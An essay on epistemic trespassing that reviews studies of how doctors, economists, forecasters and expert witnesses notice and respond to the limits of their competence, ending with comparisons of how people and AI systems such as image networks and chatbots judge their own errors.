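Ballantyne could reply that these people already have the evidence and skills they need, so they are not trespassing by his definition. The disagreement is then about what to presume when an expert speaks outside her field. It seems sensible to be suspicious when a chemist promotes a cure for cancer on television, but to welcome an electrician's comments on a wall. But overlap between fields also makes it harder for experts to notice the limits of their competence. The kidney specialist knows a good deal about some drugs and very little about others, and there is no clear boundary where her knowledge becomes inadequate.

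In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides which experts a question belongs to. One of Ballantyne's examples of a trespasser is the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of ignoring the real issues in their field. Smith points out that Dawkins has written mainly about religion for at least a decade, and that many scholars of religious studies reportedly regard the philosophers as trespassers too. He adds that a community can call its members experts when they lack the expertise they claim, which he calls "epistemic squatting". He cites a school of macroeconomists who praised one another's models although these bore little resemblance to reality.

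Smith also argues that outsiders bring benefits. They may force the established experts to improve, as he believes Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. They are also freer to contradict a consensus. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against the guidance of health authorities, which later changed their position. Outsiders may also have new ideas. Smith quotes business researchers who asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters why workers dislike wearing safety gear and how to change that. Each group produced more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

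That last result is the only experimental evidence among these benefits, and it concerns novelty. A carpenter may suggest an original design for skaters' knee pads without knowing whether it would work. This fits Ballantyne's distinction between exploring a question and holding a confident answer to it. Tufekci's case is a stronger objection, because she defended a definite answer and Smith thinks she was right. But one success does not show that outsiders who feel sure are usually right, and Smith acknowledges that many cranks also spoke confidently about the pandemic.

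### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Both writers argue from lists of well-known people, which cannot show how often experts trespass. A chemist who promotes a cancer cure may be remembered for decades, while one who declines to discuss cancer with a journalist leaves no record. Suppose ten scientists make headlines in a given year with false claims about medicine. The headlines would be the same whether journalists had put medical questions to 20 scientists, half of whom trespassed and were wrong, or to 10,000, of whom only one in a thousand did.

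Selection also affects the list of successes. Smith mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who contributed to economics, and the brewer W. S. Gosset, who contributed to statistics. Such a list leaves out mathematicians who had poor ideas about economics and soon gave up. Journalists probably add to the problem by returning to experts who will comment on anything. Ballantyne thinks microphones and television cameras make trespassing hard for public intellectuals to resist.

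To estimate how often experts answer questions outside their field, a researcher would have to record every question a group of experts received, including those they declined. Few studies come close. Most require experts to answer, so they can show how accurate and confident the experts were, but not whether they would have declined if given the choice. These studies are therefore better evidence of how well experts judge their own knowledge (monitoring) than of whether they act on that judgment (control).

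### Doctors and patients with two illnesses

In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) tested whether doctors notice when a patient has two diseases, one of which may lie outside their specialty. Twenty-eight general practitioners, 21 psychiatrists and 25 residents from a hospital emergency department in Switzerland watched short videos of an actor playing a patient. Two of the eight patients had one disease and the other six had two. Some pairs were entirely physical or entirely mental, while others combined a physical disease with a mental one, such as diabetes with post-traumatic stress disorder.

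Each video had three clips of about half a minute. In the first, the patient walked in and sat down. In the others, he described more and more symptoms. After each clip, the doctors listed possible diagnoses and gave their confidence in each as a percentage.

Hausmann and colleagues measured how well doctors distinguished patients with two diseases from patients with one. The measure, d′, comes from research on perception:

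d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here a hit means diagnosing two diseases when the patient has two, and a false alarm means diagnosing two when the patient has only one. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A doctor who diagnosed two diseases equally often in both kinds of patient would have a d′ of 0.

The average d′ was 1.43 when both diseases fell within the doctor's specialty and 0.84 when they did not. At the overall false alarm rate of 7%, these values correspond to recognizing about 48% and 26% of the patients with two diseases, respectively. General practitioners showed the largest difference, with a d′ of about 2 in their own field and less than 1 outside it. Psychiatrists also did worse outside their field, but the residents did not. The residents see a wide mix of patients, and their department studies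 multimorbidity (having two or more chronic conditions), so they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

Overall, the doctors missed the combination in 71% of the two-disease cases, excluding those in which they were too unsure for the researchers to count a diagnosis. Yet 69% of all the diagnoses they gave were accurate, so the typical error was to identify one disease and overlook the other.

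At first, doctors were less confident about patients with two diseases than about patients with one. After the first clip, general practitioners' average confidence in their correct diagnoses was 10% for patients with two diseases and 21% for patients with one. For psychiatrists, the figures were 21% and 33%. Once the doctors had heard all the symptoms, their confidence was about the same for both kinds of patient.

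Confidence also did not consistently fall when a case crossed the line between physical and mental illness. These are the averages for correct diagnoses after the last clip:

| The patient's two diseases | One causes the other | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both physical | 76% | 57% |
| One physical, one mental | 79% | 56% |
| Both mental | 79% | 76% |

The cases in the middle row were partly outside the specialty of both the general practitioners and the psychiatrists. Doctors were as confident about them as about the purely physical cases. A pair of unrelated diseases usually lowered their confidence, perhaps because such pairs are rarer. The comparison is rough, since different doctors saw different cases and the figures leave out wrong diagnoses. But it gives little sign that doctors were less confident when they were less able to recognize the combination.

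A doctor cannot express doubt about a disease that has not occurred to her. If she recognizes a patient's diabetes but never thinks of trauma, she may be entirely justified in giving diabetes 80%. Her ratings don't reveal the omission because the researchers asked only about the diagnoses she had listed. In a clinic, she would need to ask herself whether the list was complete before calling a psychiatrist.

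The study may also understate how much the doctors noticed. Hausmann and colleagues inferred from the final ratings whether a doctor thought the patient had one disease or two, rather than asking directly. They counted a correct diagnosis only if the doctor gave it at least 55%, and a wrong one only at 95% or more. A doctor who suspected trauma but gave it 40% could therefore count as having missed it. Some of the apparent drop in ability outside the doctors' own fields may be justified caution.

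### Doctors who know that a case is not theirs

Doctors report less competence when asked about a named condition outside their specialty. For *Perceived competence and attitudes towards patients with suicidal behaviour* (2014), Grimholt, Haavet and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 750 Norwegian doctors. The 300 who replied rated their competence with various conditions from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

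| Patients with | General practitioners | Psychiatrists | Internists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical illness | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Depression or anxiety | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Suicidal behaviour | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Substance misuse | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The ratings follow the specialties closely, as we would expect if experts recognize when they leave their competence. But Grimholt and colleagues did not test whether the doctors' ratings were accurate. A psychiatrist could give these answers just by knowing what psychiatrists do, without being able to tell which of her decisions about a patient's heart disease were wrong. The survey also suggests that doctors who admit a weakness may do little to correct it. Internists rated their competence with suicidal patients lowest, but they were also the least interested in courses on the subject. Only 15% had taken one in the past five years, compared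 with 76% of psychiatrists.

Aljohani, Abduljabbar and colleagues (2023) also tested accuracy in *Assessing the Ability of Non-dermatology Physicians to Recognize Urgent Skin Diseases*. At a hospital in Jeddah, 161 doctors from other specialties diagnosed eight urgent skin conditions from a photograph and a short description, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On average, 61% of their answers were right, but only 25% were both right and given with full confidence. For a blistering skin infection of children, 67% of the doctors answered correctly, and 17% did so with full confidence.

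The doctors were evidently cautious about many of their correct answers. Aljohani and colleagues go too far in treating the remaining 36% as lucky guesses, since a doctor who rates her confidence at 9 out of 10 is probably not guessing. They also do not report how confident the doctors were in their wrong answers. If full confidence was equally common among those, the doctors' caution would not have helped them decide which patients to refer. Without a comparison with the doctors' own specialties, it is unclear whether the unfamiliar field made them cautious.

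### Economists outside their specialty

Economists can leave their own subfield without leaving economics, as when a specialist in taxation answers a question about trade. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Panel members can say they are uncertain or have no opinion, and they rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers to 80 questions. They counted a panel member as an expert on a question if it fell within that person's main research field.

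Economists were modestly more confident in their own field, by 0.68 points on a scale where the average was 6.1. All else being equal, economists with doctorates from Chicago were 1.51 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, and mid-career economists were 0.84 points more confident than younger ones. An economist's low confidence was therefore as much a sign of their background as of whether the question was in their field.

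Specialists were also slightly less likely to say that they were uncertain or had no opinion. People chose these responses about a quarter of the time overall, and the difference was about 3 percentage points when Gordon and Dahl compared answers to the same question. Economists therefore gave definite answers outside their field almost as often as inside it. This is some of the best available evidence on control, because everyone received the same questions and could decline to answer. Panel members sometimes gave no response at all, but this was unrelated to the type of question, so Gordon and Dahl think those members were just busy.

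The economists may still have been competent to answer questions outside their fields. On those questions they contradicted the panel's majority view no more often than specialists did, and such contradictions made up only 6% of all answers. If the majority was usually right, they had little reason to be much less confident outside their fields. But agreeing with the majority does not show that they were right, and most of the questions had no answer against which to check the panel. The economists may also have lost little competence in neighbouring fields, because they shared a basic training and could follow the debates there.

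### Forecasters who gain little from their specialty

Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to judge the chances of political and economic events, such as whether a government would keep power, and then checked their answers against what happened. Collins summarizes the resulting 2005 book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes. They did barely better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, though much better than a group of undergraduates.

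The experts Tetlock studied were no more accurate on their own subject than on others. According to Collins, specialist knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. They were also overconfident in general. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they considered 90% certain happened about 70% of the time.

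These forecasters made the opposite mistake to Pauling's. Their confidence changed at the edge of their specialty, but their accuracy did not. They knew where their subject ended, but they had little special skill at forecasting on either side of that boundary. This fits Kahneman and Klein's idea that professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks, since a scholar can understand a country's history in depth and still be unable to predict its next election.

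In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted better than generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the samples were small, the forecasters had to hurry, and the study identified specialists only by their postgraduate training and professional identity.

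A border specialist in 1997 could hardly have known that her expertise would be less useful than a nuclear specialist's. She had studied her subject seriously, she could not have learned this from the questions, and the results that could have corrected her were up to 25 years away.

### Labelled and unlabelled boundaries

Experts seem to respond more to the boundary of their field when someone has labelled it. The Norwegian doctors lowered their ratings when a questionnaire named conditions that other specialists treat. The Swiss doctors watched a patient without being told which specialty he needed, and their final confidence was about the same whether or not his diseases crossed into another field. But labels are an imperfect guide. Tetlock's forecasters responded to the label on their subject even though it had little to do with their accuracy.

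Experts can also recognize that a question belongs to another field by its unfamiliar vocabulary. A lawyer who opens an engineering report may stop at the first page of technical terms and call an engineer. An AI assistant could remove this warning by putting the report into everyday language and answering her questions fluently. Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing implies that she would feel better informed, whether or not the answers were right. She might also mistake the assistant's knowledge for her own, much as Atir and Dunning's finance students felt they knew terms no one had taught them. But greater confidence would be justified if the assistant made her more accurate. To find out whether the assistant inflates her sense of competence, researchers would have to measure how much her confidence and accuracy each rise, then test her again without it.

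The evidence for the effect of labels comes from comparing studies that used different tasks and measures. Rating one's competence with "depression" in general is also easier than judging a diagnosis for one patient. A better test would give doctors identical cases, tell half the doctors that the patient came from another department, and compare their confidence with their accuracy. If the label lowered confidence equally in right and wrong diagnoses, it would make doctors more cautious without helping them see which patients they had misjudged.

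## How people hedge, decline to answer or hand over

Experts who recognize the limits of their competence protect others only if they also respond well. A doctor who recognizes that a case belongs to another department can answer anyway, hedge with a vaguer answer, decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to someone better placed to judge it (deferral).

### Whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how people decide whether to give an answer or say "I don't know". A person searches her memory for the best answer she can find and judges how likely it is to be right. She gives the answer if that likelihood reaches a threshold and otherwise withholds it. The threshold depends on the stakes. Someone chatting over dinner might name a street she is 40% sure of, but she would want to be much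 surer as a witness in court.

The best threshold is easy to calculate when declining costs nothing. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and the answer has a probability p of being right, then answering pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If the gain from a right answer equals the loss from a wrong one, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

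Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. The students first had to answer every question and state their confidence. Then they took the test again and could skip questions. Some of them earned one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others lost ten. These are the results for the students who had to recall the answers rather than pick them from a list:

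| | Had to answer | Could skip, error cost 1 | Could skip, error cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of given answers that were right | 47% | 76% | 88% |
| Share of all 60 questions answered correctly | 47% | 38% | 39% |

Being allowed to skip questions made the students' answers far more reliable, but the students also withheld some right answers. The heavier penalty reduced the number of right answers further, though this appeared only after Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for the fact that the students who faced it happened to know more.

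A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions about whether to answer. The thresholds averaged 61% under the lighter penalty and 84% under the heavier one, so students adjusted to the penalty, though less than they should have according to the formula. They also relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. In the recall test, the gamma correlation between confidence and the decision to answer was 0.97, but the correlation between confidence and being right was 0.87.

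### When withholding does not help

Skipping questions makes a person more accurate on the ones she answers only if she is generally more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose three engineers each face 100 questions and would get 60 right if they answered them all. Each answers only when at least 70% sure, and each answers 60 questions.

| Engineer's confidence | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Accuracy |
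|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually higher when right | 50 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| Unrelated to being right | 36 | 24 | 24 | 60% |
| Usually higher when wrong | 24 | 36 | 36 | 40% |

Only the engineer in the top row has become more reliable by declining to answer. The engineer in the middle row has withheld 24 right answers for no benefit, and the one in the bottom row would have done better to answer everything. A client might think all three equally careful, because they know the same amount and say "I don't know" equally often.

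Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, with 30 students, came close to the middle row. It mixed ordinary questions with misleading ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. Students earned a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when students had to answer | 28% | 12% |
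| Mean confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Estimated threshold for answering | 68% | 63% |
| Right among the answers students chose to give | 75% | 21% |

The students relied closely on their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and used about the same threshold for both kinds of question. This helped little on the misleading questions, because the gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.26, compared with 0.90 on the ordinary ones. They had to get half their answers right to break even, and on average they lost money on the misleading questions, although they could have skipped them all.

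The misleading questions were also harder, which might have explained the result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore combined some of the ordinary questions with others so obscure that hardly anyone had an answer in mind. Students got only 11% of this new set right when they had to answer every question, but when they could decline, 63% of the answers they gave were right. People can cope with very hard questions if they can tell when they don't know the answer.

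Being free to say "I don't know" should therefore protect an expert well from error in a field whose terms she doesn't understand, but poorly in one that sounds like her own. Koriat and Goldsmith deliberately chose misleading questions, so their experiment cannot show how often professionals meet such questions.

*No Special K!* (2007) reports two further experiments, using questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam. It argues that signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure in the study of Swiss doctors, is a workable alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's framework. The dispute is mainly about how to measure the decision to answer. In both accounts, people set a criterion for answering, which helps them only if they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

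### Giving a vaguer answer

People who are unsure of a precise answer can give a coarser one, which is less likely to be wrong, instead of declining to answer. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied this option in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. They call the precision of an answer its grain size. A witness might be 30% sure that she heard a shot at twenty past six, 80% sure that it was between six and seven, and certain that it was in the evening. In their model, she gives the most precise answer that meets her confidence threshold. If she wants to be at least 75% sure, she says "between six and seven".

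Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) point out that declining to answer and answering vaguely both have a drawback in court, where a witness swears to tell the whole truth as well as nothing but the truth. She leaves something out whether she says "I don't know" or "in the evening".

An answer can be too vague to be useful, so Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, added a minimum level of informativeness to the model. An engineer who tells a client that a bridge will last "between one and 200 years" is almost certainly right, but the answer doesn't help the client. If she has no answer that is both informative enough and one she is sure enough of, she can say "I don't know." If she feels unable to say that, she must give either a useless answer or one she doubts.

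Hedging with a vaguer answer depends on monitoring as much as withholding does, because the witness has to judge how vague to be. People often judge this badly. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, students and technology professionals gave wider ranges on the subject they knew less well, but not nearly wide enough.

### When doctors ask for help

Unlike students in a memory experiment, professionals can usually order a test, look something up or ask a colleague. Meyer and colleagues' study of 118 American internists, who diagnosed easier and harder written cases, also measured whether physicians wanted such help when they needed it. Before revealing the decisive test results, the researchers asked each physician which further resources they would like, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials.

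The physicians did far worse on the harder cases and requested more reference materials for them. But they generally did not seek more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an account of the study by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

Reference materials are the most private kind of help, so the physicians may have sensed a difficulty and preferred to handle it alone. A simpler explanation is that their confidence had barely fallen, so they had little reason to call colleagues. If so, they acted sensibly on a judgment that was wrong.

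Other doctors say they notice their doubts but do not routinely ask a colleague. Miyagami, Auerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Informal peer diagnostic second opinion*, surveyed 338 inpatient clinicians at 13 hospitals. Almost all (97.3%) believed that second opinions from peers make diagnoses more accurate, and 98.2% felt safe discussing uncertainty. Yet only 51.5% said they routinely sought a second opinion when unsure of a diagnosis. The most common obstacles were lack of time (64.3%) and fear of bothering colleagues (56.6%). Feeling vulnerable was an obstacle for 39.2% of the less experienced clinicians and 26.8% of the more experienced.

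The gap between 97% and 52% suggests a failure of control, because the survey asked about times when clinicians already felt unsure. The gap may overstate the problem, since a clinician who does not ask a peer may order a scan or formally consult a specialist. The survey also relies on self-reports and leaves out cases in which clinicians felt sure but were wrong.

### Distrust of the available adviser

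Seeking advice also depends on having someone worth asking. Malik, Willis and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing the application of systems thinking in health*, surveyed 48 of the 49 physicians in charge of basic health units in a rural district of Pakistan. The survey asked whom they had contacted about cases of tuberculosis or measles that were difficult to diagnose. Thirteen had sought advice about tuberculosis and twelve about measles.

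The health service had designated advisers for both diseases, but physicians rarely consulted them. Only two of the thirteen contacted the appointed person at their tuberculosis centre, and only three of the twelve contacted their supervisor about measles. In interviews, some physicians called these advisers incompetent. One said his adviser had come to him with an X-ray and asked what to do next. Physicians preferred specialists they knew personally and could telephone, and physicians without such contacts had fewer people to ask.

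Malik and colleagues counted physicians rather than cases, so these figures do not show that physicians ignored three-quarters of their difficult cases. Four of the physicians interviewed thought they had never met a difficult case. They may have been right, or they may have missed the difficulty. The district recorded 192 measles cases in the first four months of 2013, mostly from areas these health units served, but the units' physicians had identified only three.

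Doctors may have recognized measles but not reported it, which could explain what looks like a serious failure to recognize the disease. According to one physician, superiors discouraged doctors from reporting measles because the authorities had claimed for years that most children were vaccinated. He said that doctors sent measles patients to a higher level of care without filing the report. The official record would then not show that these doctors had recognized the disease and handed over the patient.

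### When general practitioners refer

General practitioners decide every day whether to refer patients to specialists, but some referrals are routine and reveal little about whether doctors know their limits. Some physicians in Pakistan, for example, found it simplest to send every suspected case of tuberculosis, easy or hard, to a diagnostic centre.

A general practitioner may also try to hand over a patient and fail. For *The voice of the self*, Johnsson and Nordgren (2022) observed and interviewed 16 general practitioners and trainees in Sweden about stress at work. Hospital doctors sometimes gave their referrals low priority or rejected them, which the general practitioners took as distrust of their judgment. The patient then stays with a doctor who thinks someone else should see them. If this happens often, the doctor may learn to refer only patients the hospital is likely to accept,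 even if they are not the ones the doctor is least able to treat.

Johnsson and Nordgren did not measure how often this happened or whether the referrals were justified. Testing general practitioners' judgment would mean following the patients they kept as well as the ones they referred, because a doctor who refers ten seriously ill patients may have sent home another ten who were also seriously ill.

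### Why people answer despite their doubts

The students in Haifa lost nothing by skipping a question, but a professional often does. If declining costs D, answering is better on average when

p > (L − D) / (G + L)

Suppose a consultant gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 from a wrong one. If she loses nothing by declining, she should answer only when she is more than 75% sure. If she loses 2 by declining, because the client will go elsewhere, the threshold falls to 25%. In both cases she may judge perfectly how likely she is to be right. The client, who would suffer most from a wrong answer, might want her to use the higher threshold, but he cannot tell which one she is using.

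Doctors have a particular reason to sound sure, because a confident doctor reassures worried patients, as CRICO notes. One senior general practitioner in Johnsson and Nordgren's study said he wanted patients to feel that all is well. The psychiatrist and law professor Jay Katz examined doctors' reluctance to admit doubt in a 1984 essay, *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty*. A doctor who conceals her doubts from a patient may still act on them, for example by calling a specialist after the patient leaves. But a patient who doesn't know about the doubts has less reason to ask for a second opinion, which might catch an error the doctor missed.

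Some people answer a question merely because someone has asked it. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues describe a survey in the Cincinnati area that asked whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act". No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

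Unlike people in the overclaiming experiments, who said how well they knew invented terms, these respondents did not have to claim any knowledge of the act. Some may have based their answers on a guess from its name. Most stopped giving opinions when they had an easy way to decline, so many could probably tell that they knew nothing about the act. They answered because the question seemed to call for an answer. Experts may feel this pressure more strongly when a journalist or client questions them, because the questioner came to them for an answer.

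### Second opinions that are not independent

An expert who asks a colleague for a second opinion may not get an independent one. Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm, reports a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues of pathologists who gave second opinions. The pathologists were swayed by the first diagnosis when they knew it, sometimes away from the correct one. Elmore recommended that physicians giving a second opinion not see the first if the aim is an independent view.

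*Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence*, a randomized trial in outpatient care, found that input from peers made clinicians more confident about highly uncertain cases. This helps if the peers' advice is sound. But if they mostly repeat what the clinician already suspected, their agreement may seem like a separate diagnosis. She then becomes surer without becoming more accurate, and may stop looking for other diagnoses.

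Hiding the first opinion may also deprive the second doctor of useful information about the patient. A hospital could avoid this by having the second doctor write down a diagnosis before reading the first, and then discuss any difference.

### Licences and professional codes

Professions also set limits in advance, as medicine does with its specialties, so that their members do not have to recognize every boundary themselves. Licences keep untrained people out, but an American medical licence covers all of medicine and does not confine a surgeon to surgery. Some ethical codes also restrict what members do within their profession. The American National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires its members to work only in areas of their competence, and the American Psychological Association has a similar rule.

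Such a code gives an engineer a reason to decline work she knows is beyond her, and an excuse to offer a disappointed client. In the formula, it reduces the penalty for declining and increases the penalty for being wrong. It does not help her notice when work is beyond her, because she must decide for herself what her competence includes. An engineer who thinks she understands a new material can follow the code in good conscience and still make a dangerous mistake.

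More precise rules leave less to personal judgment, but people must still notice when the rules apply. Most of the pilots in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator study kept flying after conditions fell below the legal minimum for visual flight, many of them apparently without realizing it.

The evidence that people respond to incentives is better than the evidence that professional codes keep them within their competence. Koriat and Goldsmith showed that a penalty for errors makes people decline more often and answer more accurately, at least on questions where their confidence is a guide to whether they are right. The example of the advisers in Pakistan shows that a formal arrangement can go largely unused. To test a code directly, researchers would have to compare how often professionals took on work beyond their competence before and after it came into force. This is difficult because people who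 break the code without noticing will not report it.

### Experts in court

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a rule for experts who speak outside their own field. If an audience is likely to take what they say as expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, they should make clear that it is not. Under this rule, an economist on television may give her views on vaccines as long as she says she is not an expert on them.

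Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that expert witnesses should follow a stricter rule and make no claims outside their expertise that normally only a qualified expert could make. American federal law allows ordinary witnesses to report what they have perceived, while expert witnesses may testify on the basis of special knowledge, training or experience. An expert who says "this is not my field, but" and then gives an opinion is neither reporting something they perceived nor drawing on special knowledge, training or experience.

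The law already requires expert witnesses to have relevant expertise and to base their testimony on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But Satta observes that legal scholars have paid more attention to the methods than to the witness's expertise, largely because the leading court decisions are about methods. He wants judges to exclude witnesses who would stray significantly from their field, and opposing lawyers to expose any whom judges admit. He also thinks jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and record when the straying is more serious.

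His main example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face during an attempted escape in 1988. The state charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but three prosecution witnesses testified that infection was possible. One was a specialist in infectious diseases, who called the chance low but not zero. The others were a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon, who both claimed that there were known cases of transmission through saliva. A professor who researched HIV testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to believe the prosecution's witnesses.

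The surgeon had admitted in court that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, so the jurors could have known that she was outside her field. They convicted anyway. This is evidence against relying on disclaimers, but it is not conclusive. Her admission fell short of what Gerken asks for, because she did not say that her opinion was less than expert, and the jury might have convicted on the specialist's testimony alone.

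The case is also weak evidence about whether the psychologist and the surgeon could recognize their limits. Satta allows that they may have testified in bad faith, and argues that they were trespassing whatever they believed. One notorious trial doesn't show how well courts usually exclude unqualified witnesses either, because such cases don't arise when judges exclude them.

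## Whether human failure is milder because people notice it

An expert working outside her field may do less damage than a program working outside its own. The popular explanation is that she notices she has left her field. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested instead that people have more general knowledge of the world to fall back on. Either explanation could account for graceful failure, in which performance falls gradually or someone catches the errors before they do harm, so the amount of harm alone cannot show which is right.

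### Four parts of graceful failure

An error on an unfamiliar case does harm only if several things happen. Someone has to make it, then either miss it or fail to act on it, and everyone else has to miss it too. The share of unfamiliar cases that end in harm is

E × (1 − N × A) × (1 − C)

Here E is the share of cases that a person or system gets wrong, and N is the share of those errors they notice. A is the share of noticed errors they correct or hand over in time, and C is the share of the remaining errors that others catch. Four invented systems show how easily these quantities are confused:

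| Per 100 unfamiliar cases | System W | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 40 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Errors noticed | 60% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Noticed errors acted on | 100% | 100% | 75% | – |
| Remaining errors caught by others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Errors that do harm | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A hospital that counted only harm would rate all four the same. W makes twice as many errors as X but makes up for this by noticing more of them. Y notices even more than W but ignores a quarter of what it notices, and Z notices nothing and relies on colleagues. The hospital could tell W from X by making both answer every case without declining or asking for help, because W would then do harm in 40 cases and X in 20.

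The share of errors noticed can also be misleading. A system that flagged 60% of its answers at random would, on average, flag 24 of W's 40 errors, as many as W notices, but it would also flag 36 of the 60 correct answers. Researchers therefore need to know how often a person or system flags correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) measured how far accuracy falls on distorted photographs when nobody can decline to answer. The twelve types of distortion included blurring, rotation and random noise. People and three image-recognition networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain.

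People and networks did about equally well when the researchers changed only the colours. People were more accurate on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and noise that randomly changed the brightness of every pixel. As the pictures got worse, the networks' mistakes became concentrated in a few categories. One network called almost every very noisy picture a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

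Noticing can explain little of this advantage. A viewer who realized that she could not make out a picture still had to choose a category, with no colleague to ask and no time for a second look. People got more of the pictures right, so their E in the formula was lower.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained new networks on distorted pictures. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. A network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels did no better than chance when the noise instead varied the brightness of every pixel, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the same sudden drop in expert systems. People had never seen many of these exact distortions either, but a lifetime of rain, snow and poor light may have prepared them. The three original networks all date from before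 2016, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest.

### People and chatbots judge their own answers

Directly comparing how well people and machines notice their failures requires confidence ratings from both on the same questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues collected such ratings for five tasks in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). They recruited ordinary Americans online and tested versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (at first called Bard) and, in the last two tasks, Anthropic's Claude. The models date from late 2023 to March 2025.

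The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
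| Predicting Oscar winners | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Guessing what a sketch depicts | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Obscure trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Facts about an unnamed university | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

By this measure, people did not reliably beat the chatbots on any task, and three of the four chatbots beat them on trivia. But each trivia question had only two options, and people averaged 11.5 right out of 22, about what guessing would produce. When almost every answer is a guess, confidence cannot separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. People did sense that the quiz was too hard for them, since they estimated afterwards that they had got only 9.7 right. Like the doctor who says 60% about every patient, they had a fair idea of their general level but could not tell which of their answers were wrong.

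The sketching game provides the best evidence for the popular claim. Each player had 15 seconds to guess what a quick drawing showed. Players practised on five drawings with feedback, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After those 20, they estimated how many they had got right.

| Out of 20 sketches | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
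| Predicted beforehand | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |

People and ChatGPT were equally accurate, so a difference in E cannot explain the difference in their estimates. People's estimates improved after they played, while ChatGPT's got worse. Gemini got almost every guess wrong, then estimated that it had got 14 right, though its confidence in single guesses was somewhat higher for the few it got right.

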